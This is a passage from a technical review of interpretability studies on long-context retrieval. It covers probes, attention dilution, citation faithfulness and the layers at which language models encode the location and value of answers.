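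Models still make many errors when given only the target pages, and some of these are failures to read an image. Adding annotators' spreadsheet transcriptions of some of the tables to the target pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4 improved from 27.7% to 68.5%. A model that cites the right page may therefore never have encoded the value printed there.

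### Limits of quotations and citations

A correct quotation or citation is evidence about a model's internal states even when researchers can't inspect them. To write the right page number, the model must encode it in the hidden state that produces it. The model does this without a trained probe extracting the number, so the result shows that its own later layers can use the information.

But the citation and the answer come from different tokens, and the state that produced the wrong value may have encoded the right page, the right value, both or neither. In Du and colleagues' test, the recitation and the answer even come from separate runs with different instructions. Output tests also can't show which layer contained the information, or whether the model never encoded a value or encoded it but didn't use it. Researchers could probe the state that produces the value in two of the models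 in VELD-QA, Gemma 3 12B and MUSE Glimmer 30B, because their weights are public.

A model's failure to quote the relevant passage is weak evidence that it lacks information about where the passage is. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, highlighting the model's own quotes lowered accuracy by half a point, while highlighting the sentences that received the most attention raised it by 3.9 points. The attention weights contained useful information about location that the quotes did not supply, at least not in a form the researchers could match to the passage.

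Models can also cite a passage for an answer they did not take from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and report it in up to 57% of citations. They tested for it by planting words from the model's answer in another passage and checking whether the model cited that passage instead.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a stricter control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. On three datasets built from Wikipedia, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of the cited sentences. Removing the four planted words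 restores the original prompt exactly, so they must have caused the change. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57% from the original test, because Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and counted every case, while the original test counted only replies that repeated the planted words.

Similarly, in the VELD-QA errors, a model could write the wrong value first and then cite the right page because its topic matches the question. The citation would then show that the model could identify the page, but not that it had used the page for its answer.

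Wrong answers without a quotation or citation are even harder to interpret. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions it could not answer alone, each with a passage containing the answer string. The model answered only 14.6% correctly. In 61% of its failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer. Pandey concludes that small models fail to use what they retrieve. But Pandey drew the passages from about 2% of Wikipedia and chose them because they contained the answer string, so some may be about something else, in which case declining to answer may be correct.

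## A million-token corpus: single attention heads find the document the model misses

VELD-QA questions asked for a value, so models could cite the right page and still give the wrong value. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked for the location instead. Their model receives up to 10,000 short documents, each with its own four-digit code, and must output the code of the document that answers a question. This let them compare the output directly with the documents that the model's attention heads ranked highest.

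### Documents with random codes

The model, BlockSearch, is Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned only for this task. Each document in the input begins and ends with its code. In one example, a passage about the Apollo programme has the code 7421, and the question is who first landed on the moon. The codes are random, so the model can't infer a code from a document's content or position.

Document tokens can attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, while the question can attend to the whole corpus. Position numbers restart at zero for every document, and the question always starts at position 300. The order of the documents therefore doesn't affect the model, and adding documents doesn't move the target further from the question. Positional bias, which Lu and colleagues blamed for wrong answers in their tests, can't explain the errors here.

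Gollapudi and colleagues trained BlockSearch on corpora of 256 documents. They tested it on 400 web search questions from the MS MARCO dataset, with corpora of 500 to 10,000 documents, or about 45,000 to 950,000 tokens.

### Three measures in one layer

The researchers examined the last token before the first digit of the code. For each of a layer's 16 heads, they took the attention scores before the softmax and gave every document $D$ the highest score of any of its tokens:

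$$S_h(D) = \max_{t \in D} s_{h,t}$$

Here $s_{h,t}$ is head $h$'s score for token $t$. They used these scores for two measures of ranking and added a measure of what the layer passes on:

- Summed recall is the share of questions for which the target has the highest total score over all 16 heads.
- Any-head recall is the share of questions for which at least one head ranks the target first.
- Target share is the length of the part of the layer's attention output that comes from the target's tokens, divided by the length of the whole output.

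The table gives the results for layer 19 of 28 (counting from zero), where the model begins to favour a particular first digit.

| Documents | Model's code right | Any-head recall | Target share | Length of attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 0.91 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | plotted only | 0.74 | 45.4 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 0.19 | 43.0 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 0.06 | 36.9 |
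| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01 | 30.3 |

Summed recall fell fastest, from 98% with 500 documents to 6% with 5,000 and zero with 10,000. The attention output became only 36% shorter over the same range, but the target share dropped from 0.91 to 0.01. Layer 19 therefore still adds a large vector to the hidden state, but almost all of it comes from the wrong documents.

With 5,000 documents, at least one head ranked the target first on 33% of questions, and the model output the right code on 19%. So a head found the document and the model missed it on at least 14% of questions, which is at least 17% of the model's errors by the inequality from the key-value test. The minimum is 13% of errors with 2,500 documents and 8% with 10,000. The true shares may be higher, but the paper does not report how often a head ranked the target first when the model was wrong. These minimums are far above chance,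 since 16 heads choosing at random among 5,000 documents would include the target 0.3% of the time. In the key-value test, by contrast, the probe was right on nearly every error.

The paper also reports much higher figures. According to its introduction, the target usually gets the highest attention score even at a million tokens, and one row of its results table lists any-head recall on MS MARCO at 99.8% or more for every corpus size. Ties may explain the difference. Every document opens with the word "Doc" at the same position, with only a start marker before it, so this token has the same key in all of them. If a head gives its highest score to that token, all documents tie for first, and counting ties as successes would push any-head recall close to 100% whatever the question. The lower figures are safer because they require the target to rank strictly first.

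### Attention dilution

As in the earlier softmax example, a token's weight shrinks as the input grows, even if its lead over every other token stays the same. Because of this effect, called attention dilution, a head can rank the target first and still pass on mostly other documents. If each document had one token and the target scored $\Delta$ points higher than each of the $N-1$ others, its weight would be

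$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

With an advantage of 7, the weight is 69% with 500 documents and 10% with 10,000. Keeping it at 69% with 20 times as many documents would require raising the advantage by $\ln 20$, or about 3, to 10. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both derive the general requirement that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

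The formula also implies that $1/a$ increases linearly with input length. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested this for attention that has to pick out the token one, two or three places back. Linear fits explained 91% to 94% of the variation in $1/a$.

A trained model can't increase the advantage indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, with a finite vocabulary, every attention weight in a head that covers the whole input eventually falls below any chosen threshold as the input grows. The proof doesn't establish the length at which this becomes a problem, and a model with large score differences could still work well on long inputs.

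Far fewer similar documents than unrelated ones are enough to dilute attention to the target. Bansal and colleagues show that if $m$ competitors score within $\Delta$ of the target, the target's weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$. Twenty-four documents that each score only 1 point below the target would limit its weight to about 10%, even without the rest of the corpus. Each of them takes as much weight as about 400 documents that score 7 points below the target.

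In BlockSearch, the number of documents alone can't account for the drop in target share. The target's part of the attention output fell from 2.5 times the length of the rest to 0.007 times, a factor of about 350, while having twenty times as many documents should reduce the target's weight relative to the rest by a factor of only about 20. The added documents include closer competitors, and Gollapudi and colleagues also report that the target's own score fell.

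That fall must come from a change in the question's query vector, because a document's tokens never attend to other documents, so the keys for the target's text are the same in a corpus of 500 documents as in one of 10,000. The model computes the query vector from a hidden state that already includes earlier layers' attention outputs, so dilution in those layers may have weakened the ranking in layer 19.

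### At least one of sixteen heads

Computing any-head recall requires knowing the target document, because a question counts as a success if any of the 16 heads ranks that document first. The model has no such label, so it can't determine which head is right on a given question. With 5,000 documents, choosing a head at random would find the target between 2% and 33% of the time, depending on how many heads rank it first when at least one does.

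Adding up the scores of all heads picked the right document 6% of the time, while the model itself was right 19% of the time. The recall of the summed scores is therefore not an upper limit on what the model can use, because the model can weight some heads more than others and combine information from several layers.

A fairer test would choose one head using one set of questions and measure its recall on another, as careful probing studies choose a layer on validation data. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads in advance by how well they separate relevant documents from distractors. It shows that high attention to the relevant document is not enough. For example, a head that gives 30% of its attention to the relevant document and 40% to a distractor is less useful for ranking than one that gives them 20% and 5%.

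With 10,000 documents, even the generous any-head measure reaches only 8% in layer 19 and at most 14% in any layer, so the heads' rankings rarely give the target's exact location. The summed scores in layer 16 still narrow it down, putting the target among the top 32 documents for 84% of questions and among the top 256 for 96%. A random ranking would put it in the top 256 less than 3% of the time.

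### Larger corpora with closer competitors

The larger corpora are also harder because the number of similar documents competing with each target grows faster than the corpus. For each of the 400 questions, Gollapudi and colleagues collected the target and 24 similar documents that the dataset does not mark as correct, which gives 10,000 documents in total. Each smaller corpus contains all 400 targets plus a random sample of the rest. The corpus of 500 has room for only 100 of these other documents, so it includes on average 0.25 of the 24 similar documents for each question. The full corpus includes all 24, an almost 100-fold increase, although it is only 20 times larger.

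Comparing BlockSearch with a dense retriever can show how much the harder documents matter. A dense retriever turns the question and each document into one vector each, then picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. The researchers trained one from the same Qwen3-0.6B model on the same data. They also gave the task to Gemini-3-flash without training it for the task. The table shows how often each system chose the target on MS MARCO.

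| Documents | BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 16.2% |

The dense retriever scores each document separately, so attention dilution across the corpus can't affect it, but it still fell to 20%. BlockSearch did just as well as the retriever up to 1,000 documents, which suggests that BlockSearch's early losses come mostly from harder documents. Dilution better explains its additional losses at 2,500 documents and above.

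Gollapudi and colleagues present Gemini's decline as evidence that the collapse is not specific to their model. But Gemini stayed within about 4 points of the dense retriever at every size, so harder documents could also explain its decline. Gemini's attention scores are not public, so the researchers could not check whether dilution affected it.

Some of the answers counted as wrong may be right. The researchers trained on data from which an earlier project had removed distractors that actually answered the question. They describe no such filter for the test corpora, where a document similar to the target may also contain the answer. Counting right answers as wrong would lower the scores of all three systems.

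HotpotQA provides stronger evidence of a failure specific to BlockSearch. As the corpus grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the dense retriever's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, while BlockSearch's fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. A second BlockSearch, built from the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, failed with even fewer documents. Its accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 85.3% with 500 documents to 1.0% with 5,000. The target share fell from 0.64 to almost zero in the layer where the model begins to settle on a digit. Both models are very small, and the first lost 6.6 points on a general knowledge test during its retrieval training, so these internal measurements may not apply to large general-purpose models.

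### Scaling the scores and shortlisting documents

If dilution causes the extra losses, reducing it should restore accuracy. Gollapudi and colleagues tried this in two main ways. One multiplies all attention scores by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a number that each layer learns in training. The target's weight then becomes approximately

$$a \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

If $s\Delta$ is 1.2, the target's weight rises from 78% with 500 documents to 86% with 10,000. If $s\Delta$ is 0.8, it falls from 22% to 14%. Scaling therefore prevents the loss of weight in larger corpora only if the target's original advantage is large enough.

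The other method uses the model's own attention to make a shortlist. In layer 16, it adds up the heads' scores for each document and keeps the top 256. From layer 17 onwards, the model can attend only to those documents. The method needs no labels or separate search system. *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) had used attention heads in a similar way, to filter a long input while the model generates its answer.

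The table gives accuracy on the largest corpus for each dataset, which has 8,607 documents for Natural Questions and 10,000 for the others.

| Method | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With scaled scores | 16.5% | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| With shortlist | 18.8% | 34.6% | 78.5% |
| With both | 20.5% | 34.3% | 72.5% |
| Dense retriever | 20.2% | 39.6% | 79.5% |

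The paper's text gives different figures for some of these results, such as 17.8% for scaled scores on MS MARCO and 74.5% for both methods on HotpotQA. The differences are at most 2 points, or eight questions out of 400, and do not affect the comparison.

The shortlist result on HotpotQA is the paper's best evidence that the model had usable information about the location. The model answered only 0.5% of questions correctly, but using its own layer 16 scores to block the lower-ranked documents after that layer raised its accuracy to 78.5%. However, the shortlist's 256 documents match the number in each training corpus, so part of the gain may come from returning the later layers to a familiar number of documents. Testing longer shortlists could help separate this effect from that of reduced dilution.

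On MS MARCO, the shortlist contained the target for 96% of questions, yet the model chose it for only 19%. In most of the remaining errors, therefore, the model failed to pick the target from a small group of similar documents. The right code was among the model's five most probable codes for 47.5% of questions.

With 10,000 documents, scaling raised the target's share of attention in layer 19 from 0.18% to 1.9%, which is still less than the accuracy with scaling might suggest. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that scaling all heads equally is not enough, because heads differ in how sharply they need to focus as the input grows. BlockSearch learns one value of $s$ per layer, which all 16 heads share.

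A third method, which adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, reached only 2.5% on MS MARCO. The constant lowers every attention weight by the same factor, so the wrong documents outweigh the target by the same ratio as before.

Combining scaling with a shortlist does not stop the decline. LIMIT is a set of questions such as "Who likes Joshua trees?", with documents that list people's preferences. The combined method's accuracy on it fell from 50.1% with 46 documents to 13.5% with 10,000, while the dense retriever's fell from 17.6% to 2.9%.

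Bansal and colleagues found a similar weakness in general-purpose Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted one bug into a program and increased the surrounding code from 5 to 10,000 lines without changing the bug. Accuracy dropped sharply, and letting the models reason at length helped less and less as the code grew. The extra reasoning tokens are subject to the same dilution because, in a single attention layer, each token can pick up the target's content only in proportion to the attention it gives the target.

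Their remedy changes the queries instead. The model processes the input once and stores all keys and values. A few training steps on short pieces of the same input then adjust only the weights that produce the queries. This raised Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-input benchmarks. The stored keys and values did not change, so the improvement must come from the adjusted queries. This suggests that the original queries left some of the stored information unused.

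## The layers at which location can be read, and why it fades

When Lu and colleagues probed each layer for the target's location in the key-value task, accuracy rose through the early layers and was perfect by layer 13 of 32. The locations of pairs in the middle of the list became readable at later layers than the others.

Results on the document task are less regular. When the target comes first, probes are almost perfect from the early layers onward. When it is in the middle, probe accuracy peaks at a later layer and then falls. The paper is inconsistent about the last positions, which it lists both among the easiest targets and among those that need more layers.

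In Gemma-7b-it, probe accuracy for middle documents drops suddenly and recovers a few layers later. Lu and colleagues call this a brief loss of information. If the last token's state had lost the location, later layers would have had to retrieve it again from other tokens. It is at least as likely that the location was still there in a form that a linear probe could not read.

The researchers also projected the hidden states of eleven prompts, which differ only in the target's position, onto two dimensions. The average distance between neighbouring positions grows until about layer 21 and then shrinks. This is weaker evidence of fading than the probes provide, because the projection discards almost all of the 4,096 dimensions. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that such projections can mislead. Their projections separated right and wrong multiple-choice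 options most clearly in the middle layers, but a probe could still tell the options apart in the last layers.

### Later peaks and less accurate answers

Lu and colleagues then ran the document task with 35, 40, 45 and 50 documents. For each target position where peak probe accuracy exceeded 60%, they compared the layer of the peak with the model's share of correct answers. Positions with later peaks had a lower share of correct answers, and the slope was statistically significant (p < 0.00005). They conclude that a model is more likely to answer correctly if it encodes the target's location early.

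But each point in this comparison represents a position, not a prompt, and position could affect both the peak layer and accuracy. Suppose the peak is at layer 14 for documents near the ends and layer 18 for those in the middle, and the model answers 70% of prompts correctly in the first case and 55% in the second. The points would then slope downwards even if, at any given position, the model answered prompts with early and late peaks equally well. The number of documents could have the same effect, since longer inputs may both delay the peak and lower accuracy.

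The p-value also depends on the assumption that the points are independent. Four tests with eleven positions each give at most 44 points, and a p-value of 0.00005 would then correspond to a correlation of about −0.57. If the four tests mostly repeat one another, so that only the eleven positions count as independent, the same correlation gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The layer where accuracy peaks is a noisy measure. When accuracy is nearly flat over several layers, small fluctuations determine which one is highest. In the binding study, Ravulapalli and colleagues selected layers 19, 14 and 21 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M across three random seeds. The first layer where accuracy comes close to its maximum would be a more stable measure.

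To separate these causes, researchers could hold the passage's position and the number of documents fixed. For each prompt, they would record the first layer from which the probe's prediction remains correct, then check whether that layer comes later when the model answers wrongly.

Models with a later selected layer do not generally answer less accurately. Across the 16 models in the binding study, the rank correlation between the depth of the selected layer and generation accuracy is about +0.35. This is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models, but it has the opposite sign to the correlation across positions.

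### Layers in other studies

Other studies found information at different depths, partly because they looked for different things. Three studies in the table used shorter inputs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined how models track drinks in short stories. Wong and colleagues studied how a model chooses the letter of an option. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked about facts learned in training, such as a person's citizenship. The percentages in the last column are depths, except in the row for Karim and colleagues, where they are probe accuracies.

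| Study | Models | Information | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, key-value task | Llama 3 8B | Position of the pair | Perfect by layer 13 of 32 (41%) |
| Lu and colleagues, document task | Llama 3 8B | Position of the document | Most positions peak around layer 18 of 32 (56%) |
| *SelfElicit* | Six models, 7B to 70B | Evidence sentences, from attention | Deeper half better than shallower half |
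| Gollapudi and colleagues | BlockSearch, 0.6B | Target document, from attention | Layers 16 and 19 of 28 (57% and 68%) |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Place of the right drink, then its name | Layers 34 to 52 of 80 (43% to 65%), then after layer 56 (70%) |
| Wong and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-8B | Position of the chosen option, then its letter | Middle layers, then late layers at a later token |
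| Ravulapalli and colleagues | 16 models, 0.4B to 14B | Task assigned to the queried name | 49% to 92%, depending on the model |
| Karim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Requested value, on wrong answers | 8% accuracy at layer 18 of 36, 74% at the last |
| Rana | Four models, 1B to 9B | The model's answer about a stored fact | Becomes readable at 47% to 71% |

Locations tend to become readable earlier than values, but this comparison mixes different models and tasks. In the binding study alone, the selected layers average 49% to 57% of depth in the three largest Pythia models and 84% to 92% in the Qwen models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. The choice of model therefore matters at least as much as the kind of information. Rana's result for Llama-3.1-8B is an exception to the pattern, because the model's answer becomes readable at layer 15, before most document positions peak in Llama 3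 8B.

The evidence is more consistent within one model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the binding study selected layers 32 and 33. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* patched the instruction-tuned version of this model and found that, among the last eight layers, only the attention outputs of layers 32 and 33 closed more than 6% of the difference between the failing and successful runs. So the requested value probably reaches the last token at around these layers. That would explain why the probe at layer 18 recovered it on only 8% of wrong answers, and it implies that a probe at layer 18 would do poorly on right answers too. The paper gives no probe accuracy for right answers, so this remains untested.

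The state at layer 18 might already have encoded the value's location. But a location probe could not have tested this on those prompts, because the requested value always came first, so the label would never have changed.

Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, found a similar late effect by measuring how much evidence influences a model's yes-or-no decision, compared with a prompt of the same format and length that lacks the evidence's content. In three open models, this influence was almost zero in early layers and rose sharply only in late ones.

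### Why probe accuracy can fall

A fall in probe accuracy looks like a loss of information, but it need not be one. Let $H_\ell$ be the hidden states of all tokens after layer $\ell$, and $Z$ the position of the target. The model computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ alone, so

$$I(Z;H_{\ell+1}) \ \le\ I(Z;H_\ell).$$

A later layer cannot add information about the input to the full set of hidden states. The last token's state can still gain information, because attention copies it from other tokens. This is why location probes at that token become more accurate in later layers.

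The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the exact state at the last token still determines the target's position. When a probe's accuracy falls, the position has become harder for a linear classifier to extract.

For example, suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 if the target is in document A and −1 if it is in document B. A linear probe can separate the two perfectly. A later layer then adds +10 or −10 to that number, depending on some unrelated property of the question. The number is now 11 or −9 for document A, and 9 or −11 for document B. Each value still identifies the document, but the best single threshold gets only three of the four cases right. If another part of the state encoded the unrelated property, the probe could subtract the added amount and separate the documents again.

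Layers can also make information easier to read. If two numbers in the state are each +1 or −1 and the label depends on whether they are equal, no linear probe on those two numbers can predict the label reliably. Once an MLP adds their product to the state as a third number, a linear probe can predict the label perfectly.

The last layers mainly have to produce the next token, so training puts little pressure on them to keep other information in a simple form. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap between the best layer's probe and the last layer's grows to 32 points during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this gap does not show that information disappears.

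### From a place to its content

Location may also fade because the model has finished using it. Prakash and colleagues found a process in Llama 3 70B that first works out where the answer is and then fetches it. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes her container holds, the process is as follows:

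1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each character and container as first or second in the story.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the state of each drink's token encodes the marks of its character and container, and a mark for the drink itself.
3. By layer 34, the last token has received the marks of the character and container in the question. Attention matches them with those at "coffee" and copies the drink's mark, "second".
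4. From layer 34 to 52, the last token's state contains this mark, which acts as a pointer. It gives the place of the answer but not the word.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention follows the pointer to the second drink and copies "coffee" into the last token's state.

The researchers tested the last two steps with a second story, which had the characters in the opposite order and new drinks. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the last token's state from this story into the model's run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the copied state contained the word itself.

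Copying the state at layers 34 to 52 usually made the model answer "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. The copied state pointed to the first drink, which was beer in the original story.

All 80 cases were stories that the model answered correctly, so replacing a pointer with its content is part of normal, successful processing. But the experiment shows only which information determines the output, so the pointer could remain readable after layer 56 without affecting the output.

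In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same change within a single layer of Gemma-2-2b-it. They copied the last token's state from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into a prompt that did not contain that word. Copying the state at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had no "cod" to point to, but copying it one layer later did.

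Information can also become readable at a different token. Wong and colleagues trained probes to predict which of four options the model would choose. They then shuffled the option letters but kept the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, probes on the middle layers still identified the position of the chosen option, but not its new letter. Near the answer, probes on late layers identified the new letter but not the position. Wong and colleagues suggest that the choice no longer needs to be readable at the line break once attention has copied it to the answer tokens. Lu and colleagues probed only the last token, so a late peak there could follow an earlier peak at another token, such as a word in the question.

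The results of Lu and colleagues fit the pointer account only partly. With the logit lens, the probability of the correct answer's first token is nearly the same for every target position until layer 20. At that layer, soon after most location probes peak, the probability rises sharply if the target is the last document. This could be the point at which the model fetches the answer, although the probabilities are tiny. But under the pointer account, location should fade wherever the model successfully fetches the answer. Lu and colleagues report that it fades for documents in the middle, where models tend to answer less accurately, so something else probably contributes.

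### Why middle positions are harder

Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that models use three signals to look up an item in a list, and separated them by copying the last token's state between two prompts:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| List | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea |
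| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

With the state from the second prompt, the model's answer to the first depends on which signal it follows:

- The positional signal is "second in the list", which gives "jam".
- The lexical signal is the name "Ann", which gives "ale".
- The reflexive signal is a direct pointer to the word "pie", which gives "pie".

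Position alone determined the answer only when it pointed to the first or last of the twenty groups. When it pointed to a group in the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers. Many answers that matched none of the three signals came from groups close to the indicated position.

The researchers described this with a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

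$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals indicate. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the position. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single group, by a weight that also depends on its position. A neighbouring group's positional score is 14% of the peak when $\sigma$ is 0.5 but 95% when $\sigma$ is 3, at which point position can barely separate the neighbour from $i_P$.

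When fitted to Gemma-2-2b-it, the formula reproduced the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating all groups as equally likely. The same mixture of signals appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Longer inputs weaken the lookup further. When the researchers spread 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The lexical signal also weakened, and the researchers suggest the two effects together may explain why models lose facts in the middle of long inputs.

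A blurred position would also explain why Lu and colleagues saw location fade for documents but reported no fading for key-value pairs. An error of two places can make the probe pick a neighbouring document label, but it wouldn't cause a mistake with key-value labels, which are more widely spaced. If so, the document probe's mistakes in late layers should mostly be neighbouring labels, which the researchers could check with their existing probes. The account doesn't explain why middle targets need more layers, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran most of their tests at a single layer per model.

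### Fading on right and wrong answers

If location fades because the model has fetched the content, it should fade at least as much on right answers as on wrong ones. A model that found the document but never fetched its content might keep the location readable for longer. If fading causes the errors, it should be stronger on wrong answers. Lu and colleagues did not split their layer curves by whether the answer was right, so their data can't distinguish these explanations.

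The binding study contains an indirect comparison for values. In the main experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues chose the layer by probe accuracy on all validation prompts. For steering, they used only the validation prompts that the model got wrong. This led to an earlier layer in three of the eight models:

| Model | Layer chosen on all prompts | Layer chosen on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 29 or 30 | 14 |
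| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 or 26 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 18 or 19 | 15 |

In three others, the two choices were at most one layer apart. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B, which made few errors, the layer chosen on wrong answers was one to four layers later. In some models, the right task may be easiest to read before late layers converge on the wrong one. But the steering prompts had fewer pairs and more filler, and DeepSeek's probe was barely better than the baseline on wrong answers in the main experiment.

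Rana found that answers about stored facts do not fade the way location does. Rana compared the state at each layer with the average state for each possible answer, and used the nearest average to predict which answer the model gave. In all four models, accuracy jumps within one layer and stays high, ending at 86% to 94% near the output. The jump is partly due to the method, since trained classifiers do not show it. The method predicts the answer the model gave, whether right or wrong, so wrong answers become readable and stay readable in the same way.

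An older study shows a decline in late layers that does cause errors. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with systematically wrong labels, and used the logit lens to measure how often each layer favoured the right label for a new input. In early layers, accuracy was similar to that with correctly labelled examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on most datasets, and accuracy with wrong labels then declined.

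Halawi and colleagues removed parts of the model after layer 16 to find the cause. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 datasets.

| Parts removed after layer 16 | Wrong labels in examples | Correct labels in examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention heads therefore caused most of the decline, apparently by copying the wrong labels from the examples. The effect was much smaller in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, less than the standard error. The closest parallel among the later experiments is the one whose filler repeats a competing value, because that filler also gives late attention heads a wrong answer to copy.

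## What a correct probe on a wrong answer proves

Suppose a prompt contains the line `Maria: paint`, the model answers "sweep" to a question about Maria's task, and a probe on the last token's hidden state outputs "paint". It is tempting to conclude that the model had the right answer and lost it on the way to the output. This conclusion combines four claims:

1. The hidden state contains the right answer.
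2. The model worked out that answer, and the probe only reads it.
3. The information disappears between the hidden state and the output.
4. The model normally uses this information to answer.

The first claim is true but trivial. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, both in trained networks and in networks with random weights. The other three claims need separate evidence.

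### The scores and the choice

The third claim overlooks a step, because the model computes a logit for every candidate before it picks the highest. Let $Z$ be the right answer, $R$ the last token's final hidden state, $S$ the candidates' logits and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest logit. The model computes $S$ from $R$, and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$, so the uncertainty about the right answer can't shrink along the way:

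$$H(Z \mid R) \ \le\ H(Z \mid S) \ \le\ H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

A correct probe on a wrong answer is evidence that the first and last terms differ, but it does not show whether the difference arises in computing the scores or in choosing the highest one. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample in which the scores keep all the information about the right answer. The right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state is $Z$, and the two candidates' logits are $(0, Z-2)$.

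| Right answer | Logit of 0 | Logit of 1 | Model's output | Probe on the state | Decoder of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model always outputs 0, so it is wrong half the time, and the probe gives the right answer whenever the model is wrong. But the second logit also identifies the answer, since it is −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when the answer is 1. The three uncertainties are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Adding 1.5 to the second logit would correct every error, so the errors come from a constant bias against answer 1.

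Real models can come close to this. In Karim and colleagues' single-key task, Qwen2.5-3B rarely gave the right output, although the right value nearly always had the highest logit among the candidates. Ravulapalli and Chadha report a related case in six models that had to track a variable's value through Python programs. When the models answered wrongly, a probe recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would, but it didn't outperform the model's own logits in any of them.

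A decoder that can use the logits of the whole vocabulary loses almost no information at the last step. Pythia-1.4B's output matrix turns the 2,048 numbers of the final state into about 50,000 logits. Unless the matrix is degenerate, those logits determine the 2,048 numbers exactly. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this property in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* to compress a model's full output probabilities without loss and recover hidden prompts from them. It remains open whether the logits of the candidate words alone reveal as much as the final state does.

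### Decoding the state and the logits on the same errors

A fair test is to train one decoder on the final state and another on the candidates' logits, then compare them on the same wrong answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B, with six bindings per prompt and 25 candidate tasks. They worded the training, validation and test prompts differently. The table gives the logit decoder's log loss (the average of $-\ln p$) minus the state decoder's, so a positive difference would favour the state decoder.

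| Training step | Wrong answers | Difference in log loss | 95% interval | State decoder right | Logit decoder right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
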